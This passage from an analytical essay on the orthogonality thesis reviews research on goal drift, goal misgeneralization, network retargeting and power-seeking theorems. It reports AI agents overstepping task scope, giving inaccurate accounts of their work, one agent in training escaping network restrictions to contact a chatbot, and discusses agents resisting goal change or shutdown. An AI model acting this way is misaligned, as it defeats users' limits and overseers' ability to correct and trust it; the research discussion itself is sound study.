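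A language agent may also start on the goal it was given and later stop pursuing it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines *goal drift* as a tendency to deviate from a neutral baseline when the environment contains competing goals, or after the agent has pursued another goal as a means to its own goal. For example, an agent might spend a long time on a temporary assignment and then fail to return fully to its original one.

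All the agents Arike and colleagues tested drifted more when the task was long, required adaptation and put pressure on the agent to change its goal. The amount of drift varied widely between agents of different ability. They found evidence that drift is partly due to pattern-matching, as agents become more likely to continue patterns in their context as it grows longer. The arm can't drift in this way because its network receives the target again at every step, whereas a language agent's instruction is one passage in a growing record of its own actions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up study, uses the same test code to examine how contextual pressure can undermine an agent's goals.

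An agent can also keep its goal but use less than its full ability to pursue it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines *goal-directedness* as a model's willingness to use its capabilities for the goal it was given. Success rates alone can't measure this, because they depend on both willingness and skill. Everitt and colleagues therefore take account of what a model can do when judging its performance on a larger task that combines several abilities. For example, a model isn't using a skill it has if it measures objects accurately when that is its only task but guesses carelessly when measuring is one step in a building task.

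Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks, and most were not fully goal-directed. For the comparison with the arm, this means that a model's competence at a goal has two parts: its ability to achieve the goal, and how fully it uses that ability when instructed.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined one agent more closely. The agent's behaviour changed little when the environment changed in ways that kept the task equally difficult, which suggests that it was pursuing the goal and not just repeating a familiar route. But objects that only looked like goals could distract it.

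### Agents that exceed their instructions

Arike and Everitt's measurements date from spring 2025, and newer models have a different problem. They may pursue a task so persistently that they exceed what the user authorised. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model tended to act outside the scope of its tasks without checking back for instructions. In some tests it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and OpenAI found it more deceptive than its predecessor. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it also sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

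These were OpenAI's internal tests, and neither account says how often the problems occurred. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the earlier GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on. The institute stressed that these attacks were simulated.

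Some agents have also exceeded their limits outside simulations. Mint reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run ended about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said this agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

In these cases, the agents seem to have treated completing the task as more important than the limits on how to complete it, rather than replacing their assigned goals with unrelated ones. Some of these limits are in the prompt, but users leave many others unstated and expect the model to know them. An agent can therefore be highly competent at its assigned task and still do something the user would have forbidden.

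Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between pushing through obstacles and staying within the permitted scope. OpenAI is still investigating why the model became worse at staying within scope. If training for persistence is the cause, making a model better at finishing tasks can also change which instructions it follows. Goals and competence would then be harder to separate in practice than a network with a separate input for the goal suggests.

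## Whether the goal input is the agent's own goal

The box-pushing arm moves toward a new target as readily as toward the old one, so it is unclear whether any target was ever the arm's own goal. There are at least three ways to describe such a policy:

- *The input is its goal.* While the input stays fixed, the arm is an agent with that target as its goal. A new input makes it an agent with a different goal.
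- *Its goal is to comply.* The arm has one permanent goal, which is to satisfy whatever input it receives. The target only tells it how.
- *It has no goal.* The arm has many conditional behaviours, such as pushing left when the target is on the left, and "goal" is a convenient summary of them.

In ordinary use, all three descriptions predict the same movements. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts an agent's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well without further training. This standard is deliberately modest and requires neither an internal representation of the goal nor a desire to achieve it. By this standard the arm has its target as a goal, but someone who thinks the arm has no goal could still agree that it meets the standard.

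The disagreement is easier to test if it is about which description predicts behaviour better. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply a test of this kind, which compares two probabilities for a path τ:

P(τ if the agent has a goal) = sum over goals R of P(R) × P(τ | R)

P(τ if the agent follows a fixed rule) = sum over rules d of P(d) × P(τ | d)

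One test used paths on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. When the paths led from random starting points straight to one square, the test gave a probability of over 99.9% that a goal explained them, even when the agent was heading for the wrong square. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the probability was about 7%. However, a program generated all these paths, and the fixed rules responded only to what was directly in front of the agent. The test can therefore rule out simple reflexes, but a neural network can store much more complicated conditional behaviour.

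### Resistance to a new goal

Another possible test is whether an agent resists a change of goal. Bostrom argues that an agent with a final goal usually has a reason to keep it, since an agent that loses the goal will stop working toward it. The arm doesn't resist, but it couldn't, because none of its actions affect its goal input.

Suppose the arm could pull a lever that changes its target to the box's current position. Pulling the lever takes 5 steps, and pushing the box to the original target takes 40. An attempt lasts 50 steps, and the arm loses 1 point for each step before success. What the arm learns about the lever depends on how the training program scores each attempt.

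| How the program scores the arm | Push the box | Pull the lever |
|---|---|---|
| By the target currently in the input | −40 | −5 |
| By the original target, which the arm can't see after pulling the lever | −40 | −50 |
| By the usual value update, with the same goal before and after each step | −40 | −45 |

Scoring by the current input rewards the arm for giving itself an easy target. One might expect this behavior from an agent whose only goal is to satisfy its input. Scoring by the original target rewards the arm for leaving the input alone, and would also reward it for stopping anyone else from pulling the lever.

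The usual update estimates the value of the next state as though the arm will keep pursuing the old target, so the only penalty for pulling the lever is the 5 wasted steps. Hindsight relabeling has the same effect, since every stored record contains a single goal. An arm trained this way has no reason to seek or prevent a change of input. Training never rewarded it for keeping the target, so its lack of resistance is weak evidence about whether the target is its goal.

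### Rewards for obedience

Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that explicitly rewards obedience. A hierarchy of learners guides one agent through a maze to find a goal. The top manager is responsible for the whole maze, each manager one level down for a quarter of it, and each manager below that for a sixteenth. A manager can command the level below to move the agent north, south, east or west into the next area, or to search for the goal in the current one. Only the lowest level moves the agent. A sub-manager's state includes the command, much as the arm's input includes the target.

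A manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out the command, whether or not this helps with the manager's own task. Suppose the goal is just east of the agent, but the manager mistakenly commands a move south. The manager rewards the sub-manager for going south but not for going east, even though going east reaches the goal. The sub-manager also has no access to the command its manager received.

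Low-level managers can therefore become competent before the system has ever reached the main goal. In a 32-by-32 maze, the hierarchy learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning at first, because many of its low-level actions were wasted, but later it learned much faster. When the researchers moved the goal, the hierarchy was slow to stop searching the old location, but then it explored efficiently. It could also make large moves that the current goal didn't require, such as crossing from one quarter of the maze to another. Dayan and Hinton advise caution about the comparison with Q-learning, since they did little to tune the learning settings.

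The top manager's goal is clearly not a sub-manager's goal, since a sub-manager has no access to it and gets no reward for achieving it. It is less clear whether the sub-manager's goal is the current command or obedience in general. Its value estimates measure the length of the path to completing the current command, so it gets no benefit from moving to places where later commands would be easier. This is evidence against a strong version of the compliance reading, in which the agent tries to satisfy as many commands as possible.

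Dayan and Hinton's own description is closer to the view that a sub-manager has no goal. For them, a command's meaning to a trained sub-manager is its effect on the sub-manager's choices. They compare the system to a rat's mind made of "little Skinners", after the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner. One reply is that a goal may be nothing more than such an effect on choices in any agent. A command to go south directs many different movements towards one result, and a new command directs them towards another.

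### Competence that outlasts the intended goal

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one that training rewarded. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

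The agent's critic and actor had also learned different goals. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, and adding a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the actor kept moving it right in all 114 cases where it got that far. If the agent had a single goal, the critic should not have given its highest values to a place where the actor didn't stop.

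In a second game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening it uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the attempt trying to collect the pictures of keys that showed its inventory in the corner of the screen.

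*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of this game that shows the ambiguity clearly. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that values only chests, because both collect every key and then open chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values keys makes long detours for 7 keys it can't use. Its behaviour suggests that it now pursues keys for their own sake, although in training they were a means of opening chests.

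Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often with an expert partner that showed it the order. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and did far worse than a random policy, although it could observe its own negative rewards. It still navigated skilfully, but to the wrong places. When they instead turned its view upside down, the agent lost that competence and got stuck.

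A language model can also seem to be trying to comply when it has learned something simpler. Shah and colleagues gave the model Gopher ten example conversations about sums with two unknown values, in which the model asked for each value before answering. Gopher also asked the right questions when there were one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked a question, such as "What's 6?" It had partly learned to ask at least one question, so its requests for missing values were weaker evidence than they would normally be that it was trying to carry out the task.

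Shah and colleagues point out that researchers designed many of these cases to produce the failure, so the cases are weak evidence of how common it is. More varied training often prevents it. *CoinRun* (2023) also reports an agent that learned to go for the coin after further experience in the new levels, even though it received no information about rewards there.

These results show that a skill such as jumping over obstacles can serve a goal other than the one it developed for. But the substitute goals were all closely related to the intended ones, so the experiments don't show that the same skill could serve an arbitrary goal. The results also weaken the case for the compliance reading. If a red mark always showed the arm's target during training, the arm could learn to push the box to the mark and ignore its goal input. It would get full rewards until the mark and the input indicated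 different targets.

### Changing a goal inside a network

Langosco and colleagues inferred an agent's goal mainly from its behaviour. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal inside one of the networks that Langosco's team had trained. The network takes a picture of a maze as input and has no separate goal input. Training rewarded it for reaching cheese that was always in a 5-by-5 area in the top right corner.

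When the cheese was away from the corner, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the corner. The researchers studied about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes split at a junction. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, which is also the accuracy of always predicting that it would. A prediction based on three distances was right in 82.4%. One was the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese, which mattered even when the number of steps was the same. An agent whose only goal was to reach the cheese quickly should consider only the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

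About halfway through the network, its signals form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. In 11 of these grids, high values marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these 11 grids with the corresponding grids from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the junction in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

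They then edited the grids by hand. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers often sent the agent toward the corresponding part of the maze. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and made each square the target in turn. They scored each target by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the t correct moves toward it:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 with an edit to one grid and 0.695 with edits to all 11. These scores are probabilities per move rather than success rates. At 0.695 per move, an agent would complete a 20-move route without a mistake less than once in 1,000 attempts, although it might still arrive after some wrong turns. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in ways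 the researchers didn't find.

In another test, Mini and colleagues recorded how the network's signals changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. With a similar edit for the top right corner, adding the difference made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it had no effect. If the network stored the strength of each goal as a single adjustable quantity, one would expect both edits to work in both directions.

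It is also unclear whether editing the cheese grids changes the agent's goal. The edited network may still have the goal of reaching the cheese but misjudge its location, like a driver who ends up in the wrong town because someone moved a road sign. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese signal often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which fits this explanation. An operator might not care about the difference, but changing what an agent perceives is weaker evidence that goals and competence are separate than changing what it pursues.

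### Retargeting a search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposes a more ambitious edit, which he calls retargeting the search. By *search* he means a process that evaluates possible plans and selects one that achieves a goal. Someone with good enough tools for examining a network would find its search process and its internal concept of what people want it to pursue, then make that concept the goal of the search.

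The proposal works only if the network has developed a suitable concept, such as what the user intends, and contains a general-purpose search process that works with different goals. If both are true, a network could have something like the arm's goal input even though nobody designed it to have one.

The second assumption matters more for separating goals from competence. In the comments on the post, one critic argues that a network limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so most of its ability would have to lie in thinking of a few good plans, and that ability may be specific to its goal. Another commenter gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised shortcuts for winning. If its goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, those shortcuts would be of little use and its tables of solved endgames would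 need recalculating.

Wentworth replies that a general search process can create its own shortcuts. For example, a planner can ignore the walls of a maze and use straight-line distance as a rough guide between any two points. He also points out that people do very varied tasks at work, which suggests that human minds contain a search process that can take on different goals. The critic accepts that a network could work this way, but expects real systems to depend more on skills specific to their training.

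The maze network doesn't settle the disagreement. Its sensitivity to straight-line distance could come from a general shortcut, but Mini and colleagues don't show that it searches. The edits worked less well far from the usual route, which suggests that some of its competence was specific to its training goal. If most competence is like this, changing a capable agent's goal could mean retraining many of its skills.

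The other assumption also has difficulties. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* objects that a network's concept of what people care about might be very fuzzy, and that the tools would have to identify it reliably. Wentworth himself would not trust the method with a superintelligent system, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

### How well each reading fits

The no-goal reading is hard to refute, because any policy can be described as a rule that turns inputs into actions. It works well for simple agents such as the one in the bit-flipping problem, where the rule "flip any bit that differs from the target" fully describes what the agent needs to do, and calling the target its goal adds little. It also suits the CoinRun agent, whose actor and critic disagreed, and the maze network, whose choice between the cheese and the corner depended partly on straight-line distance.

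The no-goal reading works less well for the box-pushing arm. The arm's movements vary with where the box starts and how it rolls, but the box still ends up close to the target. A list of conditional behaviours covering all these cases would be very long unless it included a general rule for getting the box to the target. With that rule included, the no-goal reading would differ from the input-as-goal reading mostly in wording.

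The target given to the arm therefore seems best described as the arm's own goal, at least for targets like those in its training. The main objection is that the arm gives up each target without resistance. But Bostrom's argument that agents will resist changes to their goals applies to agents that can foresee such a change and act on it, and the arm can do neither. People also drop some goals as soon as they are asked, and we don't usually conclude that they never had them. A stronger doubt is whether the target belongs to the arm itself or only to the arm and its operator together.

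The compliance reading describes what the designers wanted and explains why the arm switches targets so easily, but it has less support as a claim about the arm itself. Training rewards don't guarantee that an agent has learned to follow its input, and the usual value update gives the arm no incentive to prefer one next input over another. A defender could reply that compliance doesn't require such a preference, since an employee can follow every item on a job sheet without trying to influence what goes on it. But this weaker reading predicts the same behaviour from the arm as the view that each input is its goal.

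The two readings imply different behavior in agents that can influence their own instructions. A language agent might be able to edit its task file or persuade a user to ask for something easier. If it did so to make success more likely, it would be acting like an agent whose goal is to have its instructions satisfied. If it protected the original task from changes, that task would look more like a goal of its own. Language models also have standing preferences from training and can drift from their prompts, so the instruction may be only one of several goals that affect their behavior.

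## Whether goal-conditioned agents show that orthogonality is achievable

Even if a target or an instruction counts as an agent's own goal, the orthogonality thesis claims much more, since it covers almost every goal and every level of intelligence. An argument from goal-conditioned agents to the thesis needs five premises:

1. The same weights serve different goals with similar competence.
2. The inputs that specify those goals count as final goals.
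3. The range of inputs approaches "more or less any" goal.
4. The pattern holds at high levels of intelligence.
5. Training can produce such agents at an acceptable cost.

Orthogonality in design and orthogonality at runtime need different premises, because the first requires a possible agent for each goal and the second requires one agent that can take on any goal.

| Premise | Needed for the design claim? | Needed for the runtime claim? |
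|---|---|---|
| Same weights, similar competence | No, each goal could have its own agent | Yes |
| Inputs count as final goals | Only for an agent whose input never changes | Yes |
| Almost any goal | Yes | Yes |
| High intelligence | Yes | Yes, if it is to cover capable agents |
| Acceptable cost | Only as a claim about what people can build in practice | Only as a claim about what people can build in practice |

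### Similar competence at different goals

Some goals are harder than others for any agent, so an agent can be similarly competent at two goals and still succeed at them at different rates. A fairer measure compares the agent's success rate on each goal with that of the best possible agent, as Richens and colleagues do in their theorem about world models.

Robotics researchers rarely report this measure because nobody knows how well the best possible agent would do. Schaul and colleagues could calculate it on their small grids, where their network did well on new goals scattered among its training goals but poorly on goals in a room with no training goals. The premise is therefore well supported for goals close to those in training, but much less so for goals further away. This gap counts against the runtime claim but not the design claim, because an engineer could train a second agent on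 goals in the other room.

### An agent whose input never changes

The previous section left some doubt about whether a changeable input is the agent's own goal. Fixing the input removes much of that doubt. Suppose an engineer permanently sets the arm's input to one position. The arm is then an ordinary agent with one purpose, and it will push the box to the same place whether its goal is to reach that position or to comply with its input. The engineer could make more copies, each set to a different position. These would form a small family of equally skilled agents with different fixed goals, which is all the design claim requires within this range of goals.

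A sceptic could reply that a compliant agent still pursues the position only because the input specifies it. This matters only for agents that can influence their own input, which the arm can't do. Language models raise a further problem. Fixing a model's instruction leaves its other trained preferences in place, so copies with different instructions would differ in one goal and share the rest.

### Range and intelligence together

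The agents with the most clearly separated goals are the least intelligent ones. The box-pushing arm takes its goal as a separate input, but it accepts only positions and is not highly intelligent. Forward-backward agents accept any reward function, though the fixed-length vector that encodes it leaves out many of the differences between rewards. Language models accept any goal that someone can put into words and are by far the most capable of these systems, but their behaviour also depends the most on preferences that are not in the input. They therefore provide the strongest support for the premises about range and intelligence, but the weakest for the premise about final goals.

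Defenders of the thesis can point out that nothing in the experiments suggests a barrier between particular goals and high ability. Agents failed at goals that were distant, or that required controlling a difficult body or having data the agents lacked, but otherwise the content of the goal seemed to matter little. However, researchers chose these goals because they could specify and score them, so the experiments never included goals that might conflict with competence. For example, an agent might want to fill the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is a prime number. The goal is easy to state, but the false belief could interfere with any planning that uses arithmetic. Bostrom's "more or less" allows for some exceptions of this kind, and the dispute is over how many there are.

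### Narrow training and general intelligence

Discussions of the orthogonality thesis usually assume that a general intelligence exists and then consider what goals it could have. In *The orthogonality question is an engineering question*, Showell instead starts with a specific goal and asks whether developers could realistically create a general intelligence that has it. This version of the question is about what results developers can expect from their design choices, and experiments can help answer it.

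Showell thinks the evidence so far suggests that orthogonality is not achievable in practice. Researchers have trained systems on narrow goals since the early days of reinforcement learning, and none of those systems has become generally intelligent. Protein-folding models only predict protein structures, and a chess engine has no model of anything beyond the board. Predicting text has led to broader abilities than most other objectives, but Showell describes language models as uneven even at language tasks and poor at understanding images or acting in physical environments. Each failure is usually weak evidence that a narrow training signal contains too little information to produce general ability. Showell accepts that an enormous amount of computation might change this, but considers that irrelevant to what developers can achieve.

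The description of language models is outdated, since current ones routinely work with images and carry out long tasks with software tools. This improvement doesn't refute Showell, because those models train on very broad data and many kinds of task. They may even support the view that general ability requires broad training.

A more serious difficulty is that an agent can have a narrow goal without a narrow training signal, as goal-conditioned agents show. A developer can train an agent on many goals, so that it learns a skill they all share, and then fix its input to a single goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that their arm learned faster when trained on many goals, even when only one target mattered. Their result supports Showell's claim that narrow training teaches too little, but it also suggests a way around the problem. In principle, a developer could do the same with a generally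 intelligent system that takes its goal as an input.

Showell could answer that no one has yet done this with a final goal. The arm is not generally intelligent, and a language model given a narrow instruction still has the habits and preferences it got from its broad training. If broad training always produces such preferences, developers may be unable to build a general intelligence that cares only about, say, protein folding. So the engineering question remains open, though the failure of chess engines to become general is little evidence either way.

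### The cost of flexibility

The AI researcher Beren Millidge raises a different practical objection, based on efficiency. He grants that designers might be able to build an agent for any goal, but questions whether a single agent should be expected to switch freely between goals.

Full separation is possible in an agent with three parts. A world model predicts the consequences of each plan, a reward function ranks those consequences, and a planner searches for the plan whose consequences rank highest. An operator can replace the reward function without changing the other two parts. The agent will then plan for the new goal as well as it did for the old one, because its predictions don't depend on the goal.

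Most trained agents don't work this way. In *model-free* reinforcement learning, the agent learns values or actions directly, without predicting what will happen. Millidge describes what it learns as distilled heuristics that tend to earn reward, in contrast to tree search, which looks for high reward each time it chooses an action. These heuristics depend on the reward used in training, so a policy trained for one reward function may perform very badly under another, and retraining may be the only fix.

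Developers accept this loss because planning takes much more computation than running a learned policy. Suppose a robot has four possible moves and plans ten moves ahead. An exhaustive planner compares 4¹⁰ sequences, or about a million, before each move, whereas a learned policy runs its network once. Practical planners skip most of the sequences but still do much more work per move than a policy. Training a policy does the work of planning in advance and spreads it over every later use, which researchers call *amortization*.

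An agent can save still more by learning less about the world. If it trains only on reward, as the early deep Q-learning agents did, training favors keeping only the information that helps earn that reward. A delivery robot trained this way might never learn which windows open. Changing the robot's goal later would not recover this information, because its network never stored it.

A fully flexible agent therefore has to learn and keep facts that are useless for its current goal in case another goal needs them. It can't take shortcuts that work only for one task, or turn frequently repeated plans into habits. These disadvantages grow with the number of possible goals, which Millidge connects to "no free lunch" theorems about the limits of methods that are supposed to work equally well on every problem. He expects real systems, like human brains, to be partly modular and to fall somewhere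 between full flexibility and full specialisation. How quickly the disadvantages grow would then affect whether the future contains one very general system, several of them, or many specialists.

Complete generality also required a lot of computational resources in goal-conditioned learning, both for Kaelbling's table of distances and for the exact representation of all reward functions, which Zheng and colleagues analysed.

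Partial generality can take much less computation than full generality. A goal-conditioned policy runs its network once per action and amortizes its training over a family of goals as well as over time. The arm learned faster when it trained on many targets, which shows that flexibility within such a family can make training more efficient. The extra computation seems to depend on how much the goals have in common. It might be small for different positions of a box and very large for goals that require unrelated knowledge.

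Millidge's and Showell's objections are in tension. Millidge expects training for a single goal to be efficient, while Showell expects it to produce only a narrow system. Both could be right. If general ability requires training on many goals, developers of capable systems have to build in some flexibility whether or not they want it. The remaining work would be to extend this flexibility from the training goals to all the others.

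### Replies about possibility and human goals

One reply to the cost argument is that it doesn't affect the orthogonality thesis, which is about what could exist. Millidge's argument is compatible with this reply, since it is only about orthogonality at runtime.

This reply makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative. Developers want to know which goals their systems are likely to end up with, and they can't learn that from a claim about what is possible. If some goals were a thousand times harder than others to combine with high intelligence, the thesis would still be true, but people would probably never build agents with those goals.

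A stronger form of the thesis holds that an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of computing how to achieve the goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of aliens who offer a million dollars' worth of wealth for every paperclip people make. Although people had never cared about paperclips before, they would have no special trouble working out how to make many of them, because they could use their existing ability to predict and plan.

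The paperclips in this example are a means to wealth, so the story shows that people can redirect their skill without changing their final goals. On the compliance reading, goal-conditioned agents show only the same thing. Defenders of orthogonality would reply that the reasoning about paperclips is the same whatever the reason for wanting them. They can also say that the strong form of the thesis concerns what a designer could build from scratch with a good enough understanding of intelligence, rather than what current training methods produce. In that case, evidence from today's trained networks doesn't refute the strong form, but it can't do much to confirm it either.

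Another reply is that an agent does need extensive training to pursue many different goals, but language models have already had much of it. To predict human writing, a network has to predict what people with very different aims would write, so it may be able to pursue any goal that a person would plausibly have. That would be a limited form of orthogonality at runtime, though it would cover a much wider range of goals than the robot arm's. It would also explain why a model can switch from drafting a complaint to defending the company without retraining.

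This explanation does not cover goals that no human writer would have, and those make up most of the space that Bostrom had in mind. A model may also be better at describing how someone would pursue a goal than at pursuing it through a long series of actions. Developers now add reinforcement learning that rewards successful outcomes, which could make some goals easier than others. For example, training on long strategy games might make an agent better at goals that involve winning and gathering resources, but no better at pleasant conversation. How much of the original flexibility survives such training is an empirical question.

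### Selection for intelligence

Even if people could give any goal to an intelligent agent, the goal might not last. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, accepts that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality and that a brilliant machine devoted to paperclips is possible. It disputes the further claim that an agent that reflects on itself and continues to improve should be expected to keep a simple goal it acquired in training.

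The argument is that when self-improving agents compete in complex environments, those whose goals directly favour intelligence, knowledge of the world and open options should do better than the rest. An agent devoted to paperclips has to preserve a workable concept of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and keep valuing paperclips after discovering that this goal was an accident of training. It also has to reject changes to its motivation that would make it more adaptable, while rivals without these burdens pursue capability for its own sake. Following the philosopher Nick Land, the author concludes that if agents converge on any final goal, it will be greater intelligence.

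An earlier post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, makes a simpler version of the argument. An AI that doesn't waste resources on paperclips will become better at surviving than one that does, and will eventually replace it. The goal an AI starts with is therefore unstable.

Suppose two agents could each grow by 10% a year, but one spends 1% of its gains on paperclips and so grows by 9.9%. After 1,000 years, it will be about 40% as large as its rival, and after 5,000 years about 1% as large. But a patient agent could grow as fast as its rival by making no paperclips until the competition was over. The standard defence of the orthogonality thesis is that knowledge and resources are useful for almost any goal, so an agent can gather them without valuing them for their own sake.

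The author answers that such an agent might behave well in the short term but have a less stable motivation, because its goal has to survive every change in its understanding and every opportunity to modify itself. The argument depends on whether this is a real disadvantage. An agent that understands the danger would have a strong reason to protect its goal, and it isn't clear why this should take more effort than a rival needs to preserve its own love of intelligence.

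The author also considers an agent that wins once and then prevents all further competition. He or she calls this the strongest objection and replies that keeping permanent control would be hard. The agent would have to repair itself, supervise its descendants and anticipate unfamiliar threats, so it would still need to become more intelligent. That seems right, but an agent can need intelligence without adopting it as a final goal.

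Selection need not favour intelligence. A commenter on the post gives the example of ants, which are very successful because they suit their environments. Similarly, software agents that copy themselves using few resources and change quickly might outcompete more intelligent ones. Another commenter replies that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

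Goal-conditioned agents provide only indirect evidence about this dispute. The author would count it against the argument if increasingly capable models kept their exact training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, but existing agents often don't keep theirs. Langosco and colleagues' key-collecting agent seemed to turn a means into an end, but this made it worse at its task, and nothing in the experiment selected for intelligence. Researchers have also measured drift in language agents, but it was not toward greater intelligence. These agents lose or change their goals without converging on the one the argument predicts.

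For now, people mostly decide which agents are kept. A company that wants an obedient assistant will discard models that ignore instructions and pursue their own improvement instead. This selection pressure could keep an agent's goals tied to its input for as long as people control which agents survive. It might be much weaker for agents that could copy or modify themselves without permission.

### Retargeting and power

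If people can separate an agent's goal from its skill, they can correct a bad goal without losing the skill, but they can also give the same skill to a harmful goal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, identify the less obvious risk that a flexible agent may make similar choices, such as staying active and keeping its options open, for most of its possible goals.

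Their condition compares two sets of outcomes, A and B. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in A, where θ is a setting such as a reward function. The agent's decision-making is *retargetable* from A to B if there is a way of rearranging the setting, φ, such that

if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φ·θ) > f(A | φ·θ)

In words, whenever a setting makes the agent favour A, the rearranged setting makes it favour B. If n different rearrangements do this and no two of them ever produce the same result, then every setting that favours A has n counterparts that favour B. It follows that, among all the rearrangements of any setting,

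number that favour B ≥ n × number that favour A

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Pac-Man, who can go left and be killed by a ghost or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
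| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

If death is best, swapping its value with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. Because there are two such swaps, survival is best under at least twice as many assignments as death is, in this case four against two. Turner and Tadepalli count survival as power-seeking in a modest sense, because a character can still reach several outcomes only while alive.

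The theorem can apply even to an agent that doesn't choose the best outcome. In one example, a dial has six positions, and the agent dies in position 1 and survives in the other five. An agent that chooses death whatever its setting is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli also argue that better training methods are more retargetable. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an early deep Q-learning algorithm can't train an agent to leave the first room, so changing the reward won't send the agent elsewhere. A method that explores three more rooms can train an agent to leave for a sword if the sword is worth more than the key in the first room. Swapping the rewards for the key and sword then changes where the agent ends up. If the same holds in the real world, an agent would have to be quite capable before most of its possible goals gave it a reason to resist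 being switched off. They call this extension speculative and say their results do not prove that people will build such agents.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" treats retargetability mainly as a property of training, where a different reward produces a different policy. The same mathematics can apply to a goal input. If an operator can ask a trained Pac-Man agent for death, a cherry or an apple, and the agent always complies, then it avoids the ghost for two of the three requests. With orthogonality at runtime, a single agent would show the same pattern across its goals that separately trained agents show across their rewards.

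### What counting goals leaves out

Counting the goals that would lead to a behaviour predicts how likely that behaviour is only if the goals are about equally likely. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that designers choose goals deliberately. A theorem about all possible reward functions shows what might happen if designers used no judgement, but a separate argument is needed to show that they are likely to choose badly. The same applies to the goals users give an agent, since users don't pick their requests at random. Most people who ask a model to summarise a report don't want it to take over the computer it runs on.

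Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops another objection to an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues that the retargetability result generalises. He imagines replacing an agent's single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Dreamland contains so many possible futures that, by the theorem's method of counting, most reward functions would favour entering it. In the Pac-Man example, dividing death into five outcomes would make the count five to two in favour of death.

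Defenders could accept that agents would enter Dreamland, but designers could then make agents safe by providing a Dreamland. Or they could say that a sensible agent would value all the states in Dreamland about the same, because it would see little difference between them. Thorstad has some sympathy with this second answer, but accepting it means giving up the assumption that every rearrangement of values deserves equal weight. Without that assumption, the original count no longer shows that agents will avoid shutdown.

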